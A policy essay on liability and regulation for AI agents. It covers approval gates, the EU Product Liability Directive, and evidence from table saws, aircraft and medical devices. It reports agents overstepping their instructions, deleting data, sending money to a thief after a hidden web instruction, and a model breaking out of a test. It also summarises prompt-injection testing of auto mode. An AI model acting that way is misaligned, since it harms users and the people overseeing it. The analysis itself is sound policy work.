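
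In the 2026 experiment with paid testers, auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. It would have let 116 through, and the testers caught only six of those, so adding human approval after it would have helped very little. That July, the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents through prompt injection, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. The average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09% without auto mode, so most of the protection in that test came from the models themselves. A comparable review mode made a bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%.

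The loss of usefulness was also small. In March, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. In the same evaluation, however, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic later strengthened the check. In tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the check's miss rate on deliberately difficult attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

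Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the outside tests, so it has an interest in the outcome. However, it does not present auto mode as complete protection and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What a rule would have to require

A law that requires developers to include a control is easy to enforce, but it does not ensure that the control has any effect. For example, Claude Code's original design would have complied with a law that only required coding agents to ask before running a command. An inspector would have found a working approval prompt in every copy, even though users approved nearly everything or turned the prompt off.

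Anthropic concludes that governments should not require human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its data support that conclusion but do not count against a narrower rule requiring approval only for irreversible actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The figure is rough because an AI model classified the actions, but it suggests that the narrower rule would interrupt people less than once in a hundred actions.

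A duty to make the control usable would need a measure of success, such as the one in Anthropic's experiment. An independent tester could insert fake dangerous requests into ordinary work and count how many people refuse them, at the start and after several hours. The regulator could set a minimum refusal rate and let the developer decide how to reach it, whether by asking fewer questions, explaining them better or using a second model to filter them. The tester would have to choose the fake requests, since a developer could otherwise pass by using obviously dangerous ones.

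This is more demanding than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. Overseers who are aware of it can still click "approve" 50 times in a row.

The rule should also assume that people will sometimes need to turn a gate off. The German surveys distinguish temporary from permanent bypasses, and DGUV considers the permanent ones especially dangerous because they endanger people who do not know about them. An agent could restore its gate automatically after an hour, show all its users that the gate is off, and record who made the change. In the later German survey, 72.4% of respondents chose "intelligent safeguards", including controls that detect a bypass, more than chose any other measure.

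Some of these duties have to fall on the firm that deploys the agent. A developer can supply a deputy approver setting, but only the firm can appoint the deputy and stop managers from encouraging staff to skip the gate. The 1974 Act's ban on disabling safety devices is a useful model because it applied to businesses, not individual owners. A similar rule for agents could bar firms and their software contractors from permanently removing a required gate, without punishing a clerk who followed instructions.

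Usability tests with hundreds of people are expensive for a small developer, and "usable" is vaguer than "fitted", so a usability standard would lose some of the certainty that makes rules attractive. Liability avoids the need to define "usable". A developer that pays when a clerk approves a forged bill has a reason to find out whether clerks read the requests, and to redesign the gate if they don't. That reason disappears if the developer can escape liability by proving that the clerk clicked "approve". Courts would therefore have to treat careless approval as something a developer should expect, much as the machinery standards treat the bypassing of an awkward guard.

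## Does the cost of harm reach the developer? The revised Product Liability Directive

Liability can improve an approval gate, or any other part of an agent's design, only if the developer pays when the agent does harm. Supporters tend to assume that developers will pay, but critics expect much of the cost to stay with victims who suffered losses the law does not cover, signed away their claims or cannot prove what happened.

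The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, offers a good test of this disagreement. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026 (the original text gave 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May 2026). Products already on sale stay under the old law, but a substantially modified product counts as a new one, even if the modification is a software update. An update that gave a bill-reading agent the power to pay bills would probably be a substantial modification.

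### Software, damage and defects

Article 4 defines software as a product. According to the directive's preamble, this includes AI systems, whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. This settles for Europe whether software is a product, a question that still divides US courts. Information is not a product, so a chatbot's false answer may fall outside the directive, but an agent that deletes a file has done more than supply information.

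Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects. A business that gives away an open-weight model to attract customers for its other services may not be exempt.

Under Articles 5 and 6, only people can claim compensation, not companies, and only for three kinds of damage:

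- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the product itself and property that the owner uses only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

If one of these occurs, the developer must also cover the resulting financial losses, such as an injured person's lost wages. But people cannot claim for lost money alone, or for a breach of privacy or discrimination. The new law makes small claims easier by dropping a €500 deduction for property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

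A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its design, its foreseeable uses, the other products it will connect to and the effect of anything it learns after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. An agent developer therefore can't escape liability by arguing that language models are unpredictable.

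The preamble also treats mistakes caused by a loss of concentration as foreseeable use, and it states that a warning does not make a defective product safe. A victim could therefore argue that a developer should expect people to stop reading approval requests after seeing dozens of them. But Article 13 lets courts reduce or refuse damages if the victim was also at fault, so a person who approved the harmful action might recover only part of the loss.

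This is strict liability in that the developer of a defective agent must pay however careful the developer was. But a court still has to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect, and a developer can argue that nobody expects an agent to ask before every action. Under Article 7, a product is also not defective merely because a better one exists, so a rival's approval gate would be useful evidence for a victim but would not win the case alone.

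### Who pays and what the victim must prove

The main defendant under Article 8 is the manufacturer, which for an agent means the agent developer. A company that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. So does a company that builds an agent for its own use, which could include a deployer that assembles one on a platform such as HubSpot's. A model developer is liable as a component maker if a defect in the model made the agent defective.

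People harmed by a product made outside the EU can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If no liable company in the EU can be found, a distributor becomes liable unless it names such a company, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. These rules make it harder for a developer outside the EU to leave victims with nobody to sue, although the company that pays may have had no part in designing the product.

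The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, and Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the developer to sort its technical records and present them in an understandable form. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.

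Courts must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage or if the product did not comply with a relevant safety rule. Once a defect is established, they must presume that it caused the damage if that kind of defect typically causes such damage.

The most important presumption for AI covers technically complex cases. If the victim still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, they need only show that the product was *likely* to be defective, or that the defect was a likely cause. The preamble gives the example of a victim who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Developers can try to rebut all these presumptions.

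### Defences and updates

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, or from a lack of safety updates that the manufacturer could have supplied. The ability to send updates counts as control. Since most agent developers can update their products at any time, they will rarely be able to use this defence. They can still avoid liability for the lack of an update if they supplied it and the customer did not install it.

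Another defence applies when even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. The 1985 law applied this test at the time of sale. The new law also refers to the period when the product was under the manufacturer's control. Suppose researchers publish a new way to trick agents six months after an agent goes on sale, and a family suffers damage a year later. A developer that could have sent an update in the meantime would find it hard to argue that the weakness was undiscoverable. But the article refers to the time of sale *or* the period of control, so developers may argue that the earlier date is enough. The preamble favours victims because it explains the defence by referring only to the period of control.

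Article 15 prevents developers from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to the injured person, so a clause in an agent's terms of service that excludes liability for lost data would not affect a claim under the Directive. National law cannot cap that liability either, whereas the 1985 law let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective products.

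### An agent erases a family's photos

A couple asks an agent to free up space on their laptop, and it permanently deletes 8,000 family photos, including the online copies. The Directive covers this loss because the victims are people, the photos are private data and the agent is a product. The couple could argue that anyone is entitled to expect such an agent to move photos to a recycle bin or ask before deleting them permanently.

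The developer may still pay very little. If a specialist can recover the photos for €900, the couple can claim the €900. If they have a free backup, they have usually suffered no financial loss. If the photos are gone for good, the developer could owe less than €900, because the photos have almost no market value and the couple can be compensated for their distress only if national law allows it.

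Professional use creates another gap. If one parent sometimes sells photos from the same collection, the Directive may not cover those photos, because its preamble excludes data used even partly for work. The Directive would, however, cover a laptop used for both work and family life if the agent damaged it.

Weak liability may be enough here because the precaution is cheap. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes photos in one of every 50,000 cleanups, and recovery costs €900 each time. The expected loss is 1.8 cents per cleanup. If a 30-day recycle bin costs half a cent per cleanup and prevents almost all of that loss, a developer that has to pay for more than about 28% of the losses saves money by adding the bin.

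### An agent drains a customer's account

Suppose an agent has access to a customer's bank account, and a hidden instruction on a website makes it send €9,000 to a thief. This is a pure economic loss, so the Directive does not cover it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also distinguishes harm to people, which agent sellers will have to pay for, from lost money, which they will not.

Many legal systems are cautious about compensating such losses because one mistake can cost a very large number of people money. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors damaged a cable and cut off the power to a steel factory. The factory recovered £368 for the metal spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It could not recover the £1,767 it would have earned from other metal while the power was off.

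National laws differ on whether the customer could sue the agent's developer for carelessness:

- In Germany, the main provision on negligence protects interests such as health and property, but not money as such. The customer would normally need a contract claim or another special ground.
- French law makes people pay for damage they cause through their fault, without a general exception for lost money.
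- English law usually refuses such claims, but *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964) allows them when the defendant took responsibility for the claimant's interests. A developer that advertised its agent as a careful manager of customers' money might fall within this exception.

So the same design mistake could cost the developer €9,000 in Paris and nothing in Berlin, unless the Berlin customer had a claim under the contract. EU consumer law limits unfair exclusions in such contracts, but the customer still has to show that the developer failed to provide what it promised.

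The customer may have a better chance of recovering the money from the bank. EU payment rules generally require banks to refund payments that the customer did not authorise, unless the customer was grossly negligent in protecting the login. Courts will have to decide whether giving an agent a password is grossly negligent, and whether a payment is unauthorised if the customer authorised the agent but not that payment. A refund from the bank gives the developer no direct reason to change the agent unless the bank can recover the money from the developer.

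JPMorgan Chase has tried to protect itself through its *Terms of use*, under which anyone who deploys an agent on the bank's systems is "responsible for any actions or errors" resulting from the agent's misinterpretations. The terms apply to agents that other people bring to the bank, not to agents that the bank supplies. They divide the loss between the bank and the user, and do not stop a customer from suing the agent's developer.

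The bank also uses technical controls. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan blocks outside agents it detects trying to log in with customers' passwords. *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites an Axios report that some agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Scalable Capital, a German bank, took a less drastic approach in August. It let customers trade through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but they had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

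These banks can protect customers even if no developer changes its agent. Their controls are evidence that the receiving system can supply an interlock, but not that the threat of damages has led agent developers to add one.

### An agent deletes a company's database

The software company that lost its production database in April 2026 would have no claim under the Directive, even if the agent it used had gone on sale in Europe after the new law took effect. Companies cannot claim, and the Directive does not cover data used for work. If the database held customers' private files, those customers might have claims, although the agent's developer could argue that the company was using the files for work.

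The company would have to rely mainly on its contract. Software suppliers often limit their liability to the fees a customer has paid over some period. Suppose the company pays €12,000 a year for an agent, the contract caps damages at a year's fees, and the deletion costs €600,000. The developer would pay at most 2% of the loss, far below the 40% to 50% needed to make the approval gate worthwhile in the invoice example.

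Courts do not always enforce such caps. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996), an error in a supplier's software led a council to overestimate its population and set a local tax too low. The contract limited the supplier's liability to £100,000. The English courts held that this limit was unreasonable, partly because the supplier was much larger than the council and had £50 million of insurance. German courts also review standard terms between businesses and generally do not let a supplier exclude liability for gross negligence. Courts are more likely to enforce a cap that the parties negotiated or one that covers only ordinary carelessness.

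The Directive deliberately leaves business losses to contracts because it aims to protect people. A company can bargain for a higher cap, demand an approval gate or choose another agent. That works for a large customer with good lawyers and engineers, but a small firm will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms and may not be able to tell from published documentation which agent has better controls. Bargaining also does not protect outsiders such as the gym customer.

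| What the agent does | Does the Directive cover it? | What else affects who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a dose that injures a care home resident | Yes | National rules on pain and suffering |
| Erases a family's photos | Yes, but mainly recovery costs | National rules on distress |
| Drains a customer's account | No | Payment rules, the contract and national negligence law |
| Deletes a company's database | No | The contract and national limits on unfair terms |
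| Posts a clinic's patient records online | No | Data protection law, under which the clinic is usually the main defendant |

The Directive therefore gives developers a stronger reason to prevent injuries than to prevent thefts or the loss of business data. The invoice agent's developer faces almost no risk of liability under it.

### Costs that still miss the developer

Even when the Directive covers the damage, the company that could have prevented it may not bear the full cost. It is hard to prove that a missing precaution caused an accident when the precaution works only some of the time. If a better model would have prevented 30% of accidents, a court probably won't find that the defect was a *likely* cause, and the Directive does not provide for damages in proportion to the chance, as Herbosch suggests.

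A court can order a developer to disclose and organise the records it has, but not to produce logs it never kept. However, missing logs make a presumption harder for the developer to rebut.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 lets the victim claim the full amount from any of them. Under Article 13, a company owes the same amount even if an outsider, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. These rules matter for prompt injection, where the attacker is usually impossible to find.

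However, the companies can shift the cost among themselves. A model developer can argue that it owes nothing because the defect came from the agent's design. Its contract might also require the agent developer to cover any claims, which Article 15 doesn't prevent because it protects only the injured person. When a small company supplies software that a customer builds into its own product, the Directive expressly allows the two to agree that the customer will not seek reimbursement. National law decides whether a large model developer can enforce such an agreement. If it can, the agent developer pays for a weakness that only the model developer can fix, though the agent developer can respond by adding controls around the model or switching to another supplier.

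Developers can also avoid paying for harm that is spread over many people. Suppose an update makes an agent delete files belonging to 20,000 families, and each spends €60 on recovery, €1.2 million in total. Hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over €60. The Directive lets a representative claim for a group where EU or national law allows it, and separate EU legislation gives consumer organisations a procedure for doing so. If a tenth of the families join and win, the developer pays €120,000, and the other €1.08 million has no effect on its decision about testing the next update.

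Some losses will exceed everything the developer owns. The Directive does not cap liability, but it does not require developers to buy insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets. Article 8(5) lets countries compensate victims of insolvent companies from a fund, preferably without using public money. Contributions to such a fund, like insurance premiums, would reward safer design only if they fell when a developer added an approval gate.

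### Which countries have adopted the Directive?

EU countries must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws and seven had taken initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

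Germany has since reformed its product liability law. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirms that parliament passed the governing coalition's reform that week. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the new rules will cover apps, AI systems and lost data from 9 December. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, and Januschewsky wrote on 4 December that the government had still not put a bill before parliament.

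A late national law matters because a victim generally cannot rely on an EU directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. An Austrian family that loses its photos in January might therefore have to argue that the older law covers software and data.

Countries cannot make the main rules stricter or weaker, but some differences will remain. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not let developers rely on the state of scientific knowledge as a defence, whereas Germany keeps this defence for most products. Draft laws in Finland and Sweden also use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions for complex products easier to obtain. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences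 may encourage victims to sue where the courts are most favourable. A developer that sells the same agent throughout Europe may then have to design it for the strictest country.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have left each country's negligence law in place but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, they would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the proposal would have covered claims by companies as well as individuals. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law and make the economy more competitive.

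The European Parliament argued about the withdrawal in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called it a big mistake and urged the Commission to bring the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay for the damage. She wants a new liability act that also covers testing and development. In an interview with Jahangir, Brando Benifei, who negotiated the AI Act for Parliament, discussed the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies behind an AI system.

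Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules and that parts of it do not yet apply. She accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a different planet when they called for more regulation.

Neither comparison fits the invoice agent well, because a firm that loses €40,000 gets little help from either the Product Liability Directive or the AI Act. The Directive already makes the manufacturer pay if an AI product injures someone or sets fire to a house, as with the phone charger. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it gives victims no right to compensation, and its strictest design duties do not apply to an agent that pays bills.

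Bringing back the 2022 proposal might not help that firm much either. It would not have created a right to recover lost money in countries whose negligence law excludes it, and it did not cover contract claims. The invoice agent is not high-risk, so the proposal's special right to evidence would not have applied. A new law would do more to improve the design of everyday agents if it made developers pay for financial losses and damaged business data.

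Van Sparrentak has identified a gap in how the Product Liability Directive covers testing. A developer can avoid liability under the directive by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. This defence could apply when a model breaks out of a test, as happened in the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face could not have claimed anyway, because it is a company. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has raised a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

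Kokalari's side could reasonably ask lawmakers to wait and see how the new Directive works before adding another law. Courts have not yet decided a case under it, and the Commission does not have to publish its first evaluation until December 2030. But lawmakers will learn little about thefts and lost business data by waiting for cases, because the Directive's text excludes them.

### Proposals for England and Wales

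England and Wales still use the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which lawmakers wrote mainly with physical products in mind. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms there, published provisional proposals for updating it. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes extending the definition of a product to software, AI systems, and design features of social media and other online platforms. People could claim for destroyed data and for damage to property they use partly for work. The existing defences would remain, with changes for digital products.

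The Commission also proposes a presumption of defect that companies could rebut, and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. If that mechanism let courts award part of the damages when causation was uncertain, it could make developers pay for omitting precautions that work only some of the time, which the Directive's presumptions do not do. The published summary of the main proposals does not include compensation for lost money alone, so the bank customer would still depend on negligence and contract law.

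The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees less need for change. It concluded in July that existing law on contracts, negligence and defective products can largely deal with harm from AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Its disagreement with the Law Commission is narrow, because the Commission is proposing to update a general law rather than create a special one for AI. But even if the law can handle a claim, the claim may be too expensive to bring. The Law Commission notes that few cases under the 1987 Act have been reported, and that those cases suggest victims may struggle to prove technical defects.

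The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year. Parliament would then have to pass a law. According to CMS's *Product liability reform*, Northern Ireland is due to adopt the EU Directive by 9 December 2026. So a developer could face different product liability rules for the same agent in Belfast and London for at least a year.

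## Has liability led manufacturers to build in safety devices?

Supporters of liability predict that manufacturers will build in safety devices if they have to pay for injuries. Other industries have faced lawsuits for long enough to test this. Table saws are a good first case because, in the United States, the same device was the subject of both an injured worker's lawsuit and a regulator's proposed rule.

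### A brake that detects fingers

A table saw's spinning blade sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. In *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimated that these blades caused about 49,000 injuries needing medical care in 2017, roughly 4,500 of them amputations. It estimated the total cost at $3.97 billion, or about $80,000 per injury, with pain and suffering making up 69% of the total.

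Stephen Gass developed a brake for table saws called SawStop in 1999. The saw puts a weak electrical signal on the blade. A finger conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so the signal changes when someone touches the blade. The brake then jams into the teeth, and the blade's momentum pulls it below the table. CPSC staff tested this by moving a probe, in place of a finger, into the blade at one metre per second. The cuts were 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres deep, too shallow to damage nerves or arteries. The SawStop company reported more than 7,000 activations in customers' workshops without a severe injury.

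The brake works much like an interlock, since the blade can keep spinning only while nobody is touching it. Unlike the seat-belt interlock, it requires no action from the user in normal work. Each activation uses up a $95 cartridge and usually ruins the blade. Wet wood or aluminium can trigger the brake, so users can switch it off for those materials, and it turns back on the next time the saw starts.

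Gass showed the brake to several large manufacturers, including Ryobi in 2000. None adopted it, and SawStop began selling its own saws. The manufacturers cited cost, weight, false activations and doubt that a small saw could absorb the force of stopping the blade. Carlos Osorio, who later sued Ryobi, alleged that they also rejected the brake because they understood that if one of them adopted it, the rest would be easier to sue.

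No court has found that such an understanding existed. SawStop brought its own lawsuit over an alleged boycott, but an appeal court ruled in 2018 that it had sued too late. Even without an agreement, though, manufacturers could plausibly have had an economic reason to avoid the brake. Under the design-defect test, a safer product on the market is evidence that a safer design was possible. If a manufacturer put the brake only on its expensive saws, people injured by its cheap ones could use that as evidence against it. Liability can therefore discourage a company from introducing a safety device gradually.

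### Osorio's lawsuit

Osorio installed wooden floors for a contractor. In April 2005 he was using a portable Ryobi saw, which his employer had bought for $179, when his left hand slipped into the blade. According to the appeal judgment in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc* (Torruella, 2011), Gass testified at trial that the brake would add less than $150 to the price of a saw. The jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million.

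Osorio had not been using the blade guard. He argued that people commonly remove it and that Ryobi should have designed the saw with that in mind. The jury found him 35% at fault, but this did not reduce the award, because the jury also found that Ryobi had broken an implied warranty that the saw was fit for use.

On appeal, Ryobi argued that a saw with a brake would be a different product, heavier and much more expensive, and that Osorio was really attacking every cheap portable saw. The court disagreed, because Osorio had proposed a specific alternative and both sides had argued about it at length. Under Massachusetts law, the jury could decide how much the extra cost and weight mattered, and Osorio did not have to prove that the brake was worth its cost. The court upheld the verdict in October 2011. Other juries could see the same evidence differently. The first jury in *Stollings v. Ryobi*,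 a similar case in Illinois, sided with the manufacturer, although an appeal court ordered a new trial in 2013.

Osorio's victory did not lead manufacturers to put brakes on ordinary saws. Twelve years later, the CPSC knew of only three companies that had ever sold saws with this kind of protection in the United States: SawStop, Bosch and Felder, whose model cost more than $25,000.

The size of the award helps to explain this. On CPSC's lowest estimate, the brake would add $193 to the cost of a portable "bench" saw, and Americans buy about 517,000 of these saws a year. Fitting the brake to all of these saws would cost manufacturers more each year than 50 verdicts like Osorio's, even after adjusting the award for inflation. There were enough amputations for that many claims, but most manufacturers behaved as if they did not expect the claims.

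CPSC's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much liability would have made the brake worthwhile for manufacturers. Over a bench saw's life, the brake would prevent about $3,150 of harm and cost $311 to $769, including replacement parts but not patent royalties. If customers would pay nothing extra for it, a strictly liable manufacturer would save money by adding it once damages covered more than about 10% to 24% of the harm. This threshold is lower than the 50% for the approval gate in the invoice example, but either liability still fell short of it or manufacturers did not believe liability would reach it.

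Liability may have had more influence on research. The jury heard that Ryobi was developing its own detection system with competitors, and Bosch later sold a saw that used a small explosive charge to push the blade out of the way without damaging it. After SawStop complained of patent infringement, the US International Trade Commission banned imports of the Bosch saw in January 2017, so American customers could no longer buy it, whatever part lawsuits had played in its development.

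### Twenty-two years without a rule

Gass and his colleagues had asked CPSC for a safety rule in April 2003. The agency took the first formal step in October 2011, six days after the Osorio judgment. It proposed a rule in 2017 and a revised one in 2023. Under the proposal, a saw could cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe approaching at one metre per second. Like the microwave oven standard, the proposal set a result and let manufacturers choose how to achieve it.

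Industry had already tried a weaker measure. From 2010, a voluntary standard required a new blade guard that is easier to remove and put back. Hospital emergency departments treated an estimated 30,100 blade injuries that year and 30,000 in 2021, even though saws with the new guard had become common. In the manufacturers' sample of accidents on such saws, more than half the users had taken the guard off. Proposals to add automatic protection to the voluntary standard failed in 2015 and 2016.

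CPSC expected its rule to bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. It also expected the price of the cheapest saws to more than double, to $400 or more, and total sales to fall by 17% to 50%. People who could not afford a new saw might keep an old one or use a more dangerous tool. The estimate of benefits was also questionable, because one CPSC study had found the risk of injury to be about seven times higher on saws without the new guard. If the guard was that effective, much of the benefit credited to the brake would disappear. CPSC gave more weight to the injury totals, which had not fallen.

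Patents were a harder problem. The National Association of Manufacturers, in *Table Saw Standard Would Cost Manufacturers*, quotes a commissioner who pointed out that the company asking for the rule held more than 100 patents on the technology. Its rivals would have had to buy a licence from it, design a device that avoided its patents, or leave the market. The SBA Office of Advocacy, the US government's advocate for small businesses, warned in its *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024) that most or all small manufacturers would leave. SawStop promised in February 2024 to give up one important patent if the rule took effect, and CPSC proposed giving companies three years to develop alternatives.

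CPSC, under new leadership, nevertheless withdrew the rule and several others on 29 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* objects to rules that impose unnecessary costs, restrict consumers' choices or reduce competition. If the agency wants to regulate the hazard again, it will have to publish a new proposal.

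The lawsuit compensated one injured man but did not change most saws, because the expected damages were too small compared with the cost of the brake. The proposed rule would have covered every new saw, but the agency took two decades and then changed its mind. SawStop's saws reached the market because an inventor thought some customers would pay for safety. Some did, but most buyers still chose a cheaper saw.

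### Liability and research spending

To see how manufacturers respond in general, economists have looked for patterns across many companies. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared large US manufacturers in the 1980s, using what each paid for product liability insurance to measure its exposure to lawsuits. Companies with higher liability costs generally spent a larger share of their revenue on research. The increase was about 15% at the average level of liability, but at very high levels, higher costs went with lower research spending.

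This is some evidence against the claim that liability stifles innovation, but weaker evidence that liability leads to safety devices. The study compared companies at roughly one time, and working on unfamiliar technology might by itself raise both a company's research spending and its premiums. Research spending also includes work that has nothing to do with safety.

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found a similar pattern by following changes over time. When US states limited doctors' liability for malpractice, patenting of medical devices fell. Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits were apparently less interested in buying equipment that reduced the risk of injury.

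### Light aircraft after 1994

In 1994 Congress stopped people from suing the manufacturer of a small aircraft once the aircraft was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this cut-off to study how manufacturers' liability affects aircraft owners and pilots. An aircraft's design doesn't change when it reaches 18, so any sudden change in accidents at that age should come from its users.

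The data covered more than 210,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. In an earlier working paper, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) explain that they sampled 20,000 of them, half of which had been in an accident, and then reweighted the sample because far fewer than half of all aircraft have accidents. They compared aircraft on either side of the age limit, before and after the law changed.

Aircraft accidents became 13.6% less likely when owners lost the right to sue the manufacturer, according to Tabarrok in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Pilots flew these aircraft less, especially at night, and more often wore seat belts and filed flight plans. This supports Shavell's point that fully compensated customers have less reason to be careful. The result doesn't show whether liability improves design, because the method holds design constant.

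According to *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008), the industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. The paper estimates that this cut sales of new aircraft by 90%, so people kept flying old ones, and that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35%. Some customers turned to homebuilt aircraft, which crash more often. The early 1980s also brought a deep recession and high interest rates, so liability probably does not explain the whole fall in sales. But Cessna, which had stopped making these aircraft because of lawsuits, started again soon after the 1994 law. Liability seems to have kept new aircraft off the market, along with any safety improvements they contained.

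### Medical implants and their suppliers

Lawsuits can also affect companies that did not design the product. Vitek, which made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek a plastic and had far more money. Makers of silicone faced similar claims over breast implants. Implants were a tiny part of these suppliers' business, and many stopped selling materials to implant makers of any kind.

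Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, treated this as a natural experiment. They compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants so that the original failures would not distort the result. In the 2019 version, they report that implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. Foreign companies, which could buy from foreign suppliers, cut back less. The suppliers' own patenting did not fall, because they had many other customers.

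Congress exempted material suppliers from most of these claims in 1998 if they had no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo do not argue that the lost implants would all have been good, since fewer new devices also means fewer failures. They found that liability did the most damage when it fell on a supplier that could not make the product safer and had little to lose by leaving the market.

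### What device makers do when patients sue

The best evidence on design comes from a second study of medical devices, which followed manufacturers through the lawsuits themselves. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched mass lawsuits with applications to sell new devices at 45 leading companies between 1995 and 2020. (Galasso and Luo (2026) is the published version.)

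During a lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, the company being sued was around 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of the same type. Competitors' applications for that type of device fell by about half as much. Applications for other types of device did not fall, and the company's applications recovered within about two years of the end of the case. Its patenting did not slow, so it seems to have kept inventing while it held back new products. One likely reason is that companies fear victims will use a redesign as evidence against the old design, since the rules that usually exclude such evidence differ between states.

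The devices that did appear during and after lawsuits seem to have been safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with them, and companies filed more patents that mentioned safety or the prevention of faults. Galasso and Luo acknowledge that, because they didn't know how often doctors used each device, the first measure shows how serious the reported problems were but not how likely a patient was to have one. Still, both measures suggest improvement, and together they are the clearest statistical sign in any of these studies that lawsuits can change design, though the change came with years of delay.

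The study also found that lawsuits depend on public information. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of about 100 types of device file some accident reports in an unpublished database, which eventually held 5.8 million reports. More public reports made a lawsuit more likely, but extra reports in the hidden database, which lawyers could not see, had no such effect.

### Cars, regulators and customers

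The hardest part of this research is separating the effect of liability from everything else that makes products safer. Cars have become much safer since the 1960s, but in that time lawsuits multiplied, federal safety standards appeared and customers began to ask about crash tests. John D. Graham tried to separate these causes in *Product Liability and Motor Vehicle Safety* (1991), mainly through case studies of particular hazards and design changes.

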